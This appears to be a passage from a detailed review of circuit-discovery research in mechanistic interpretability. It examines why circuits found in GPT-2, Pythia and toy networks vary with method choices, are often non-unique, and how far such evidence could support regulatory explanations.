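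The errors are probably nearly equal because the values outside the circuits determined most of the output and the circuits themselves made little difference, not because the search found several circuits that work equally well. The five circuits tested with matched prompts have between 10 and 23 edges, yet their errors agree to two decimal places, and so do their reported divergences from the full model. Similarly, the model's five tiny IOI circuits tested with matched prompts all had the same error.

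In GPT-2 small, most of these settings mattered less. On IOI, Méloux and colleagues got the same 20 edges from EAP-IG with blended inputs whether they used sums or medians, and whether they used averages or matched prompts. EAP found 12 edges, nine of them among those 20. The estimator could still make a large difference. EAP-IG with blended internal values found only five edges, one of which was in the usual circuit.

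Méloux and colleagues also varied the data and several settings together and collected 330 Greater-Than circuits from GPT-2 small. Of the model's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit, so the searches were far from arbitrary. Within that small set, however, they rarely agreed. Only 94 edges appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and four appeared in more than 80%. (The paper's text gives seven, but its list of frequencies shows four.)

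### Ties, thresholds and levels of comparison

After extracting two circuits, researchers still have to decide how to compare them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with eight layers and 1,024 attention heads to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They wrote the proof rules, so they knew which simple steps each compound proof required. They then compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a sparse one, trained with 75% of its weights held at zero.

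For each circuit, Sheng and Fu listed the ten heads with the most connections running through them. On proofs that both models solved, the two models' lists had a mean overlap of 0.67. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because many heads had equal counts and the software broke ties by position in the model. Both lists could therefore fill up with the same heads merely because those heads came first. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, although the circuits and the counts were unchanged. When they instead ranked heads by how much removing each one affected the model, the overlap was 0.006, close to the 0.005 expected by chance. An earlier abstract of the paper listed the selected heads among the results that stayed stable.

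A high overlap can also be weak evidence of agreement when there are few parts to choose from. Sheng and Fu repeated the search on the same sparse model and compared the ten strongest groups of connections. The overlap was about 0.8, but ten groups drawn at random from each circuit's own candidates would have overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. The order of the groups was better evidence of agreement, since it matched much more closely than chance would predict.

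In a study by Sheng and Fu, which models had the largest circuits depended on the limit set for loss. The researchers gave several models the same reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards correct answers. Before that stage, some models had learned simple proofs and then compound ones, some only simple proofs, and some only compound ones. For each model, the researchers looked for the smallest tested circuit whose loss stayed within the limit. At a limit of 0.04, the models trained on both kinds of proof had the largest circuits. At limits from 0.08 to 0.20, the models that had learned only simple proofs before reinforcement learning did. Part of this reversal may come from failed searches, since only 30% of the searches met the strictest limit and the others returned the candidate with the lowest loss.

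Another extraction method, which kept fewer types of component, found the smallest circuits, relative to the number of components available, in the models trained on both kinds of proof. A claim about which training produces the most compact circuit therefore depends on the type of circuit as well as the cutoff. The ranking stayed the same when Sheng and Fu repeated the search for the smaller circuits. It also didn't depend on whether they treated a head's query and key inputs in the larger circuits as one component or two. They recommend that researchers report the type of circuit, the search rule and cutoff, how they broke ties, and how much overlap to expect by chance.

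### Running every combination

Tests of one setting at a time don't show how often two analysts would disagree if each made a full set of reasonable choices. Psychologists address this problem with multiverse analysis, in which a researcher runs every combination of defensible choices and reports how the conclusion varies. For example, three rules for excluding participants and four ways of scoring a questionnaire give 12 analyses of the same data. The method responds to a concern psychologists raised in 2011 that researchers who don't disclose such choices can make almost any result look statistically significant.

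In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) applied the idea to indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, varying seven choices and taking every option from published software or papers.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Search objective | 7 |
| Kind of ablation | 7 |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 4, for the five kinds of ablation that use them |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
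| Threshold for choosing its size | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Five kinds of ablation with four sources each, plus two that need no source, make 22 combinations. With seven objectives, two prompt variants and five seeds, that gives 1,540 searches. Applying four metrics and three thresholds to each search gives 18,480 complete sets of choices, which Mahale calls specifications. Mahale published the plan and the criteria for success before the main run. A library error then made one search objective crash every time, leaving 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit passed the threshold rule, so 7,561 produced a result.

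### From a circuit to a regulatory statement

Mahale wanted to know whether the choices would change what a company told a regulator. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation, which under Annex IV must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. Mahale regards mechanistic interpretability as the obvious source of evidence for both. But the passages Mahale quotes don't mention circuits, and a provider might describe a system's general logic without using one.

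Mahale used fixed code to turn every circuit into a short structured statement, because a language model's own variation would have mixed with that of the circuits. In the main version, written for the person overseeing the system, the statement gives the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). There are nine possible statements, such as "early layers, distributed".

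The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(c) × [n(c) − 1] / (N × [N − 1])

Here N is the number of specifications, n(c) is the number that give statement c, and the sum runs over all statements. Suppose that five of ten specifications give "early", three give "late" and two give "middle". Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of specifications, 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 agree. The flip rate is therefore 62/90, or 0.69, and the most common statement has a share of 50%. With nine equally common statements, the flip rate would be about 0.89, which is effectively the maximum in Mahale's main test.

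### How often the statements disagreed

The flip rate was 73.2%, far above the 20% threshold for instability that Mahale had set in advance. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next most common, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. These two statements contradict each other about where the same model does the same task. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was only 0.04.

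Mahale then worked out how often specifications would still disagree if everyone made one of the choices in the same way.

| Choice that everyone makes the same way | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Kind of ablation | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

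Using the same metric lowered the flip rate most, but the rate stayed near 60%. Using the same sample of prompts made almost no difference, so for statements this coarse, sampling noise was negligible compared with the choice of method. Resampling can still change many of a circuit's individual edges.

Vaguer statements flipped less often, but the flip rate was still 57% when the statement gave only the early, middle or late layers. It was 39.5% for the simplest version for an affected person, which names a part of the input and has only two possible values. Mahale also moved the boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed circuits in nine ways, and the main flip rate stayed between 70% and 77%.

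### Large circuits, small circuits and random ones

Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size, which is part of the statement and ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges across specifications. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate dropped to 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes. Removing size from the statement as well gave rates of 27.1% and 38.2%. The search results were therefore more consistent than chance, although the pooled rates, 73.2% for the real circuits and 67.7% for the random ones, had suggested the opposite.

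The 27.5% is an average over very different cases.

| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, real circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 to 200 | 1,449 | 34–58% | 64–73% |
| 500 to 2,000 | 928 | 43–57% | 0–14% |
| 5,000 or 10,000 | 2,692 | 0% | 0% |

The largest circuits always agreed, which lowers the average flip rate. Without them, the rate at fixed size is about 45%. Their agreement is also not very informative, because a circuit of 10,000 edges contains almost a third of the model's connections and so hardly narrows down where the behaviour happens. Random circuits of 1,000 edges or more touch every head and MLP block, and they also always get the same statement. For circuits this large, the layer named may depend more on how Mahale's code assigns the label than on anything about IOI.

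Size also explains part of the clash between early and late layers, which is largely a contradiction between very large and very small circuits. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges, a third of the model, gave the same statement. Only the most common statement, "early layers, distributed", is both frequent enough and plausible for circuits of that size, so these circuits account for about two-thirds of the specifications behind it. The second most common statement describes sparse circuits, most of which had only 10 edges, a tiny fraction of the model.

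The small circuits have a more basic problem. Accuracy rose with size from 51% to 95%, so the smallest circuits did little better than guessing between the two names. An analyst who checked faithfulness would not file them as explanations of how the model succeeds, yet the 10-edge circuits make up a third of the results. Rejecting them would probably lower the flip rate, but many of the circuits left would be too large to explain much. (Mahale also found that the circuits rarely succeed on the same prompts more often than chance would predict.)

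### How far the result reaches

The flip rate describes Mahale's grid of options and doesn't predict how often two real auditors would disagree. The grid weights every option equally, while real analysts tend to use a few familiar methods and a library's default settings. An option that appears in published software may also be a poor choice in combination with others. Leaving out defensible methods such as optimal ablation doesn't make 73.2% a lower bound, contrary to Mahale's argument, because adding methods that mostly agreed with the common statement would lower the rate.

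Another difficulty is that the threshold rule discarded 52.3% of the specifications, and did so unevenly. It removed 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit, and 78% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit does alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for just over half of the remaining results instead of the planned quarter. Mahale disclosed this imbalance before the main run but did not correct for it, so the overall figure partly reflects the extra weight on comprehensiveness.

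Different statements could also have produced a different answer. Mahale tested other size boundaries and levels of detail, but every version describes either where a circuit lies or which part of the input matters. The original explanation of IOI instead describes what the heads do, such as copying a name. Two circuits in different layers might both fit that description, or neither might. Judging this automatically would be much harder than counting components, and Mahale's experiment doesn't show how stable those judgements would be.

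The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M with 924 searches, but had not run them when the paper came out in August 2026. No results appear to have been published by early December.

### A test for filing an explanation

Mahale proposes a test that a regulator could apply without deciding which analysis is right. A provider who wants to file a claim based on a circuit would have to do the following:

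1. List the choices a competent analyst could make, with a source for each option.
2. Publish fixed code that turns a circuit into a claim.
3. Run the combinations and calculate the flip rate and the share of the most common claim.
4. Report how many specifications gave no result, and break down any pooled figure, for example by circuit size.

The evidence passes at tolerance α if the most common claim has a share of at least 1 − α. Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require shares of 95%, 90% and 80%. The IOI evidence fails at all three because its most common claim has a share of 41.1%. Even the simplest statement for an affected person has a share of 72.9%, which is below the 80% required at the loosest tolerance.

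An auditor could use this test without repeating the whole analysis. By running 100 specifications drawn at random from the provider's list, the auditor could estimate the share that support a claim, with a typical error of at most five percentage points. The auditor could also ask why certain options are missing from the list and whether the discarded runs used the same metric.

The test has gaps that an auditor would need to close. As written, it measures the share of the most common claim, which may not be the claim the provider files. Its loosest tolerance also allows more disagreement than Mahale's own 20% mark for instability. If 80% of specifications give one claim and 20% give another, two specifications chosen at random disagree 32% of the time. A provider could also pass by listing only similar methods, or by making the claim so vague that every circuit supports it. Because the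 test measures agreement, not truth, an auditor would also have to check that the circuits are faithful and small enough to explain something.

A provider might instead report only the edges that most specifications agree on. The CIRCUS method does this, and its developer's essay, *The Parliament in the Model*, presents it as a remedy for circuits that change with the scoring method, the threshold and the examples. But the remaining edges may not form a circuit. Only four edges appear in more than 80% of Méloux and colleagues' 330 Greater-Than circuits, and those four don't connect the model's input to its output.

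## Why one behaviour can have many valid circuits

Two circuit searches can disagree because the edge scores are noisy, and using more prompts reduces that noise. But several circuits may also meet the researchers' criteria equally well, and then no amount of data would determine which one to choose. Méloux and colleagues borrow a term from statistics to describe this problem, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the chosen criteria.

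Suppose a statistician models a quantity as y = a × b × x and finds that y always equals 6x. The values a = 2 and b = 3 fit, but so do a = 1 and b = 6. More measurements of x and y can confirm that a × b = 6, but they can't determine a and b individually. To get a unique answer, the statistician has to add a requirement, such as a known value for a.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

In an earlier 2025 paper with Silviu Maniu, the same researchers asked whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability allow only one explanation. They trained MLPs on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are zeros and ones. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and check every candidate explanation. One network learned XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

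Researchers can look for an explanation in two ways. They can select a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what it computes, as circuit discovery does. Or they can start with an algorithm and look for the part of the network that carries it out.

The researchers first searched the XOR network for circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 combinations of a circuit and an interpretation.

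A circuit can have many readings partly because neurons output continuous values, and someone has to decide which values count as 0 and which as 1. For example, the same neuron could be read as an OR gate under one choice and an AND gate under another.

| Inputs | Neuron's output | Read with a cutoff of 0.3 | Read with a cutoff of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
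| 1 and 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Gate | | OR | AND |

If high values count as 0 instead, the neuron acts as a NOR or a NAND gate. The readings of different neurons must be consistent with one another, which rules out some combinations but can leave many others.

The approach that starts with the algorithm uses a stricter test. XOR, for instance, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these have different intermediate steps. Researchers match each step to some of the network's neurons, then replace those neurons' values with the values they take on another input. If the match is right, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's output does under the same swap. For two candidate algorithms, the researchers found 159 mappings onto the XOR network that passed this test perfectly.

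Some valid circuits for the same behaviour may differ only trivially. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that adding a part that does nothing, or describing the same activations in different coordinates, turns one faithful circuit into another. But not all the differences are trivial. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post about a similar XOR network, describes equally good circuits, neither of which contains the other.

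The number of valid explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the researchers trained it on more tasks. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also studied small MLPs on Boolean tasks and found significantly more equivalent circuits in networks with larger hidden layers. Redundancy was higher on simpler tasks, and training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness. These trends are hard to extrapolate to language models, because their vastly larger size suggests many more valid circuits than in the toy networks, while the vastly greater amount they learn suggests fewer. Researchers can't settle the question by checking every possible circuit, since the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small have 2^32,491 possible subsets.

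### Searching for circuits that don't overlap

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 directly. They searched for standalone circuits, which have to perform the task with every other edge set to zero. Their method starts from an existing search called DiscoGP, which gives each edge e an adjustable number l(e) and learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. Once it has found a first circuit R, they search again with an added penalty:

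loss = fidelity + λ₁ × sparsity + λ₂ × completeness + λ₃ × overlap

overlap = (1 / |E|) × Σ σ(l(e)), summed over the edges e in R

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model, and σ(l(e)) lies between 0 and 1 and increases as the search favours keeping edge e. The fidelity term penalises wrong answers, the sparsity term penalises large circuits, and the completeness term penalises circuits that leave the rest of the model able to do the task. The λs set the weight of each penalty. The overlap term penalises reusing edges from the first circuit.

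On IOI, this produced two circuits that always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of 2,351 edges (4.1%), about twice the 46 or so that two random circuits of these sizes would share. Both use around 70% of the model's heads and MLP blocks, and they differ mainly in how they connect them. On eight other datasets, mostly about grammar, the overlap was between 5% and 11%, and each circuit was right at least 91% of the time.

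The 4.1% is an extreme case because Chen and colleagues picked the pair of IOI circuits with the least overlap. They also ran the penalised search 20 times in a row, and the first two circuits had an overlap of 13%. Even without the penalty, two runs from different random starting points had an overlap of only 18.5%, so the penalty lowers an overlap that is already small.

### What the twenty circuits share

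The 20 penalised circuits had an average of 929 edges and an accuracy of 99.6%. Together they used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in all of them. Without the penalty, the circuits had 20 edges in common. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core.

The researchers' other results suggest that the 20 IOI circuits are one small core with different edges around it, rather than 20 separate mechanisms. The circuits share 11 edges, whereas unrelated circuits would be expected to share practically none. A circuit of just those 11 edges chose the right name more than 90% of the time. The researchers then tested smaller and smaller parts of it and arrived at the three-edge circuit, which was 86.7% accurate. Removing those three edges from the circuits they had found earlier cut the average accuracy to 52.3%, about the same as guessing. The circuits they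 found without these edges, by searching each name order separately, are better evidence of real alternatives.

The three edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and then from that head to the output. The full model's accuracy stays at 99.8% or more when any one of these edges is removed, but falls to about 31% when any two are removed. This is odd because removing one edge already breaks the chain, so removing a second must do damage in some other way.

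The chain also probably doesn't solve the task as GPT-2 does. In the original IOI study, head 7 in layer 10 was one of the heads that work against the right answer by lowering the scores of names they attend to. In the three-edge circuit, nothing feeds the head's query or key, so the prompt can't influence where it attends, and it should weight all the earlier tokens equally. The head then lowers the repeated name's score more because that name appears twice, so the circuit picks the other name, which is the right answer. If this is how it works, the circuit counts names without using the heads that detect the repetition and steer the name movers.

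### Found in the model or built by the search

A search over tens of thousands of edges may put together a solution that the full model never uses. The removed edges normally carry signals that partly cancel, and a search can choose which edges to remove so that the remaining imbalance produces the right answer. Chen and colleagues believe their circuits are all active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. But they tested the circuits with more than 95% of the model switched off.

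The accuracies with a circuit removed are also evidence against two independent mechanisms. Removing circuit A drops the model to chance, even though 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges remain. If B were self-sufficient, the model should still do well. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or B works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

Other evidence suggests that language models contain real redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on Llama-2 7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, which found that several interchangeable pathways wrote the answer in parallel while the model reasoned step by step.

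The standard for success was also lenient. A circuit passed if it ranked one name above another, even if it ranked thousands of other words above both. Using Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues found that requiring circuits to match the model's full output distribution raised the lowest overlap on IOI from 0.06 to 0.34. Under this stricter standard, all the runs shared 226 of the 787 edges that any of them used, compared with 35 of 644 when only the ranking of the two names counted. On the docstring task, the lowest overlap rose from 0.109 to 0.344, but accuracy fell from 99.8% to 88.3%.

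The researchers suggest that part of that agreement may come from edges that have little to do with the task. But someone who wants to know how GPT-2 completes these sentences, and not just how it could choose between two names, has reason to prefer the stricter standard. Even that standard doesn't give a unique circuit, since with an overlap of 0.34, about two-thirds of the two circuits' combined edges appear in only one of them.

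### The counting argument

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. They treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to the model's output scores, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. The question is then whether different sets of edges can have nearly the same sum. The argument has four steps:

1. Count the circuits. A model with E edges has "E choose s" circuits of size s, a number that grows extremely fast.
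2. Divide the possible sums into cells of width δ. If no edge changes any score by more than B, and there are D scores to match, there are at most about (2sB/δ + 1)^D cells.
3. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell, so their scores differ by no more than δ. If the cells are crowded enough, two circuits in the same cell will also have few edges in common.
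4. If the right answer leads by more than twice the possible error, both circuits choose it.

With 20 edges, for example, there are 184,756 circuits of 10 edges. Suppose each edge changes a score by at most 1 and scores must match to within 0.01. The possible values of one score then fall into 2,001 cells, each 0.01 wide, with an average of 92 circuits per cell. If a second score must also match, there are about four million cells, and it is possible that no two circuits share one.

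The same problem arises in a real model such as GPT-2 small. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge for each head and MLP block, so the model has 156 edges and at most 2^156 circuits. Each prompt adds at least one score to match. Even if rounding left only two possible values for each score, 156 prompts would allow at least as many combinations of scores as there are circuits, and IOI datasets are often larger than that. Counting alone therefore doesn't prove that different circuits have the same effect, although they still could, since an edge probably does similar things on similar prompts.

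The proof also relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the circuits stay close to the full model, although two circuits in the same cell could match each other and both differ from the full model. It also leaves out the model's rescaling steps and assumes that the edges' effects add up. These simplifications may be reasonable for small changes, but these circuits remove about 97% of the edges. The proof makes it plausible that a large, redundant model has many valid circuits, but it doesn't establish that GPT-2 has them for IOI.

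### Testing every subset of a group of neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied exhaustive search to trained language models by limiting each search to 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets. The study built on a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. A large Qwen model answers "Scar" to a riddle about who killed the father of the main character in *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the main character's name. Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. This showed that the group matters, but not that the model needs all 18 neurons or that no other group could serve the same function.

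Yavuz wrote 20 questions of this kind, in which a model has to find an intermediate answer (Simba) on the way to the final one (Scar). Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters each answered about half of them reliably. For each question a model answered reliably, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and set them to the values they have when the model answers only the first half of the question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz counted an answer as flipped if the intermediate answer then scored higher than the final one. Doing the same with random neurons never flipped an answer.

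| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with two separate sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Changing the model's answer rarely required all 12 neurons, and for 17 of the 28 flipped questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and for 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, and the confident and unconfident cases involved different questions.

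This pattern could arise because the neurons' effects roughly added up. A scaled sum of single-neuron effects explained 84 to 90% of the variation between subsets. Suppose eight neurons each reduce the answer's lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 3.5, any four of them flip the answer, so two groups with no neurons in common can each flip it. If the lead is 4.5, it takes five, and any two groups of five must overlap. Whether a group looks unique therefore depends partly on how close the model was to changing its answer.

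These experiments test whether a group of neurons is sufficient to change the right answer, whereas a circuit has to be sufficient to produce it. There may be many ways to change a model's answer even if the model has only one way of getting it right. Part of the effect was disruption, since patching in values from an unrelated question also reduced the right answer's lead considerably. Still, the groups were fairly specific, because patching them had almost the same effect on rephrased versions of their own question but much less effect on other questions.

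In a separate test with questions about capital cities, Yavuz found 12 neurons in a smaller Qwen model whose removal cut the right answer's lead by 27%. Their effects added up almost perfectly and carried over to new questions, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activations every time, so they probably supplied something the model needed for any capital question rather than information about a particular city. A group of neurons can therefore pass the usual comparison with random neurons without containing the information a researcher wants to attribute to it.

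### When it matters that an explanation isn't unique

Uniqueness may be unnecessary if an explanation lets people predict and control a model. The XOR study raises this possibility, but it treats non-identifiability as a problem for anyone who expects an explanation to provide understanding. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) doesn't discuss uniqueness, but defends the field on similarly practical grounds. One of its examples is induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a token. Their discovery led to better designs for another type of language model. Potts concedes that interpretability has yet to produce a comparable success in AI safety.

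The existence of several valid circuits for one behaviour matters little when people can check the result of using one. For example, a researcher who edits a circuit to make a model more accurate can measure whether accuracy improved, even if another circuit would have served as well. It matters more when predicting behaviour on new kinds of input, because two circuits that give the same predictions on every tested prompt may give different ones on new prompts. It matters most when the aim is to rule a behaviour out, because someone who disables a circuit to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions needs to know that no other part of the model can produce them, and a successful test on known prompts doesn't establish that.

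A second defence is that science often has several valid explanations of the same thing. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know, without asking which is the real level of explanation. Williams and colleagues would likewise judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

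An account of the heart and an account of its cells can both be true because they are compatible. This is a good reason not to insist on one level of description for a model, whether heads, neurons or something more abstract. The comparison is less helpful for two IOI circuits made of the same kinds of parts. These are also compatible if the model uses both, but then each is only part of the explanation. If the model uses only one, the other is wrong as an account of the model, however well it performs.

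Researchers could also keep uniqueness as a goal and tighten the criteria. One way is to require the smallest circuit, but Sun and Toneva don't do this because finding a minimal circuit is computationally intractable, and several circuits may tie for smallest. Another way is to combine several causal tests. In parallel circuits, where either of two routes is enough, corrupting one route changes nothing because the other still works, while restoring either one to a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that in serial circuits, where every part is necessary, corrupting finds all the parts and restoring finds only the output. Using only one of the two tests will therefore miss some kinds of structure.

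*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* tried four such tests on its XOR network. Two of them check whether a circuit can restore the behaviour and whether corrupting it destroys the behaviour. Several circuits passed both perfectly. The other two apply the same checks to everything outside the circuit, which should not restore the behaviour and should make no difference when corrupted. One set of neurons scored best on both, but several ways of connecting those neurons tied exactly.

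Stricter tests can therefore support a claim that certain components matter, even when they can't support a claim about individual edges. In a language model, researchers can apply these tests only to the candidate circuits they have found, so a circuit that outperforms the known alternatives may still have undiscovered rivals. Researchers could also remove the excluded edges in many different combinations, either random or chosen to make the circuit fail, instead of all at once. A circuit that works only because the effects of the removals happen to cancel out would fail this test, so it is a useful check on searches that may have created a solution instead of finding the one the model uses.

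## Whether circuits that look different compute differently

Two circuits that share few edges may still carry out the same computation. If they do, researchers could trust an account of how a model performs a task even when they can't trust the exact list of edges. This possibility is the best available defense of circuit explanations against the evidence that circuits change with prompts and settings.

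Researchers can test whether two circuits that look different compute differently in several ways. They can run each circuit on the prompts used to find the other, where it should fail if the model handles the two kinds of prompt differently. They can copy the model's internal state from one kind of prompt into a run on the other kind and see whether the rest of the network can still use it. They can also compare the circuits' answers prompt by prompt, since two circuits with the same overall accuracy may succeed on different prompts.

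### Copying rare and common words

Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt used all of these tests in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Their main task was pure copying. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and has to continue with the target word. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, and took all the words in a prompt from the same band. In a control condition, they mixed the bands and chose common words more often. They matched word lengths across the bands and kept the copying rule the same throughout.

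They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tested each model in five conditions, with three fresh samples of words per condition, which gave 75 circuits. The full models copied at least 93% of the words correctly, except for the smallest, which copied 30% to 67% correctly, depending on the band.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Circuit accuracy, own band | Circuit accuracy, other bands |
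|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Word frequency had a small but statistically reliable effect on which edges ACDC selected. Drawing new words from the same frequency band changed the circuits far more. Even so, circuits lost only a few points of accuracy, on average, when tested on words from another band.

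The loss is larger in one direction than the average suggests. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the two more common ones, but circuits found on the more common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer ones, about 11 points below circuits found on the rarer words themselves. The researchers attribute the difference to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. A small circuit can leave out part of a shared mechanism and fail on harder prompts, even if the model handles all the prompts the same way.

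The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from the edges that several conditions have in common. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges found in all five conditions (the strict core) reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. But in the four larger models, edges found in at least three conditions closed 99% or more of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The strict core also contained many of the heads that earlier research linked to copying, including all 25 heads in Pythia-1.4B that attend from the end of the prompt to the word the model should copy.

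The researchers also tested whether edges selected for only one band helped that band in particular. They added these edges to the strict core and calculated

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on other bands / gain on the edges' own band

The result was between 0.81 and 0.97, so the edges seemed to help every band. But the reported gains look too large for edges unique to one band. In every model, the strict core's accuracy plus the gain almost exactly equals the full circuit's accuracy (in Pythia-160M, for example, 0.62 plus 0.30 gives 0.92). So the test appears to have added everything outside the strict core, including edges that several bands share. If so, it mostly repeats the finding that whole circuits transfer.

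Circuits kept an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own band. The researchers consider this a side effect of resampling, because it vanished when they replaced the missing values with zeros. But zeros left the three largest models with almost no correct answers, so there was little room for any advantage. When the researchers used averages instead, the advantage in those models grew to between 4.8 and 6.9 points, though it varied too much to be statistically significant. The circuits may therefore still be slightly specialised.

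Swapping internal states gave a clearer result. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the end of one prompt with the stream from a prompt in another band, then checked whether the model gave the second prompt's answer. In the four larger models this happened at least 94% of the time, and swaps across bands worked as well as swaps within a band. The swaps show that the models represent the answer in an interchangeable form for rare and common words. They are weaker evidence about how the models find the answer, because they worked best near the end of the network, where the stream may already contain it. The models did settle on their answers in later layers for rare words than for common ones.

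### Keeping a component's other connections

The choice between ablating edges and whole components also matters here. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B, but not the edge from A to head C. In edge-level evaluation, C receives A's corrupted value. In source-level evaluation, every component with at least one selected edge keeps all its outgoing edges, so C receives A's clean value.

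*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares edge-level and source-level evaluation on the strict core. Across models, the core's accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level and from 0.51 to 0.99 at source level. The difference was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A researcher who used only source-level evaluation would conclude that the strict core of Pythia-1.4B nearly solves the task, although its selected edges mostly fail.

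The 85-point figure applies to this core, not to ordinary circuits. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4B were already 88% accurate at edge level, so source-level scoring could inflate their accuracy much less. Source-level scores are not always an upper bound, although the researchers recommend treating them as one. When Miller and colleagues re-scored the IOI circuit by logit difference, restricting it to its own edges raised the score. Extra connections can carry signals that oppose the right answer as well as signals that support it.

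### Checking that the tests can detect a difference

Broad transfer would mean little if circuits passed the test even when the model used different mechanisms. To check whether this happens, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads impaired only copying and removing MLP blocks impaired only recall from the table, so the researchers knew that the two rules used different parts of the model.

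Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly to new samples. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 and were 58% accurate on the other rule, compared with 50% for guessing. The tests can therefore detect clearly separate mechanisms. But two mechanisms in a pretrained model might share many components, which would make them much harder to tell apart.

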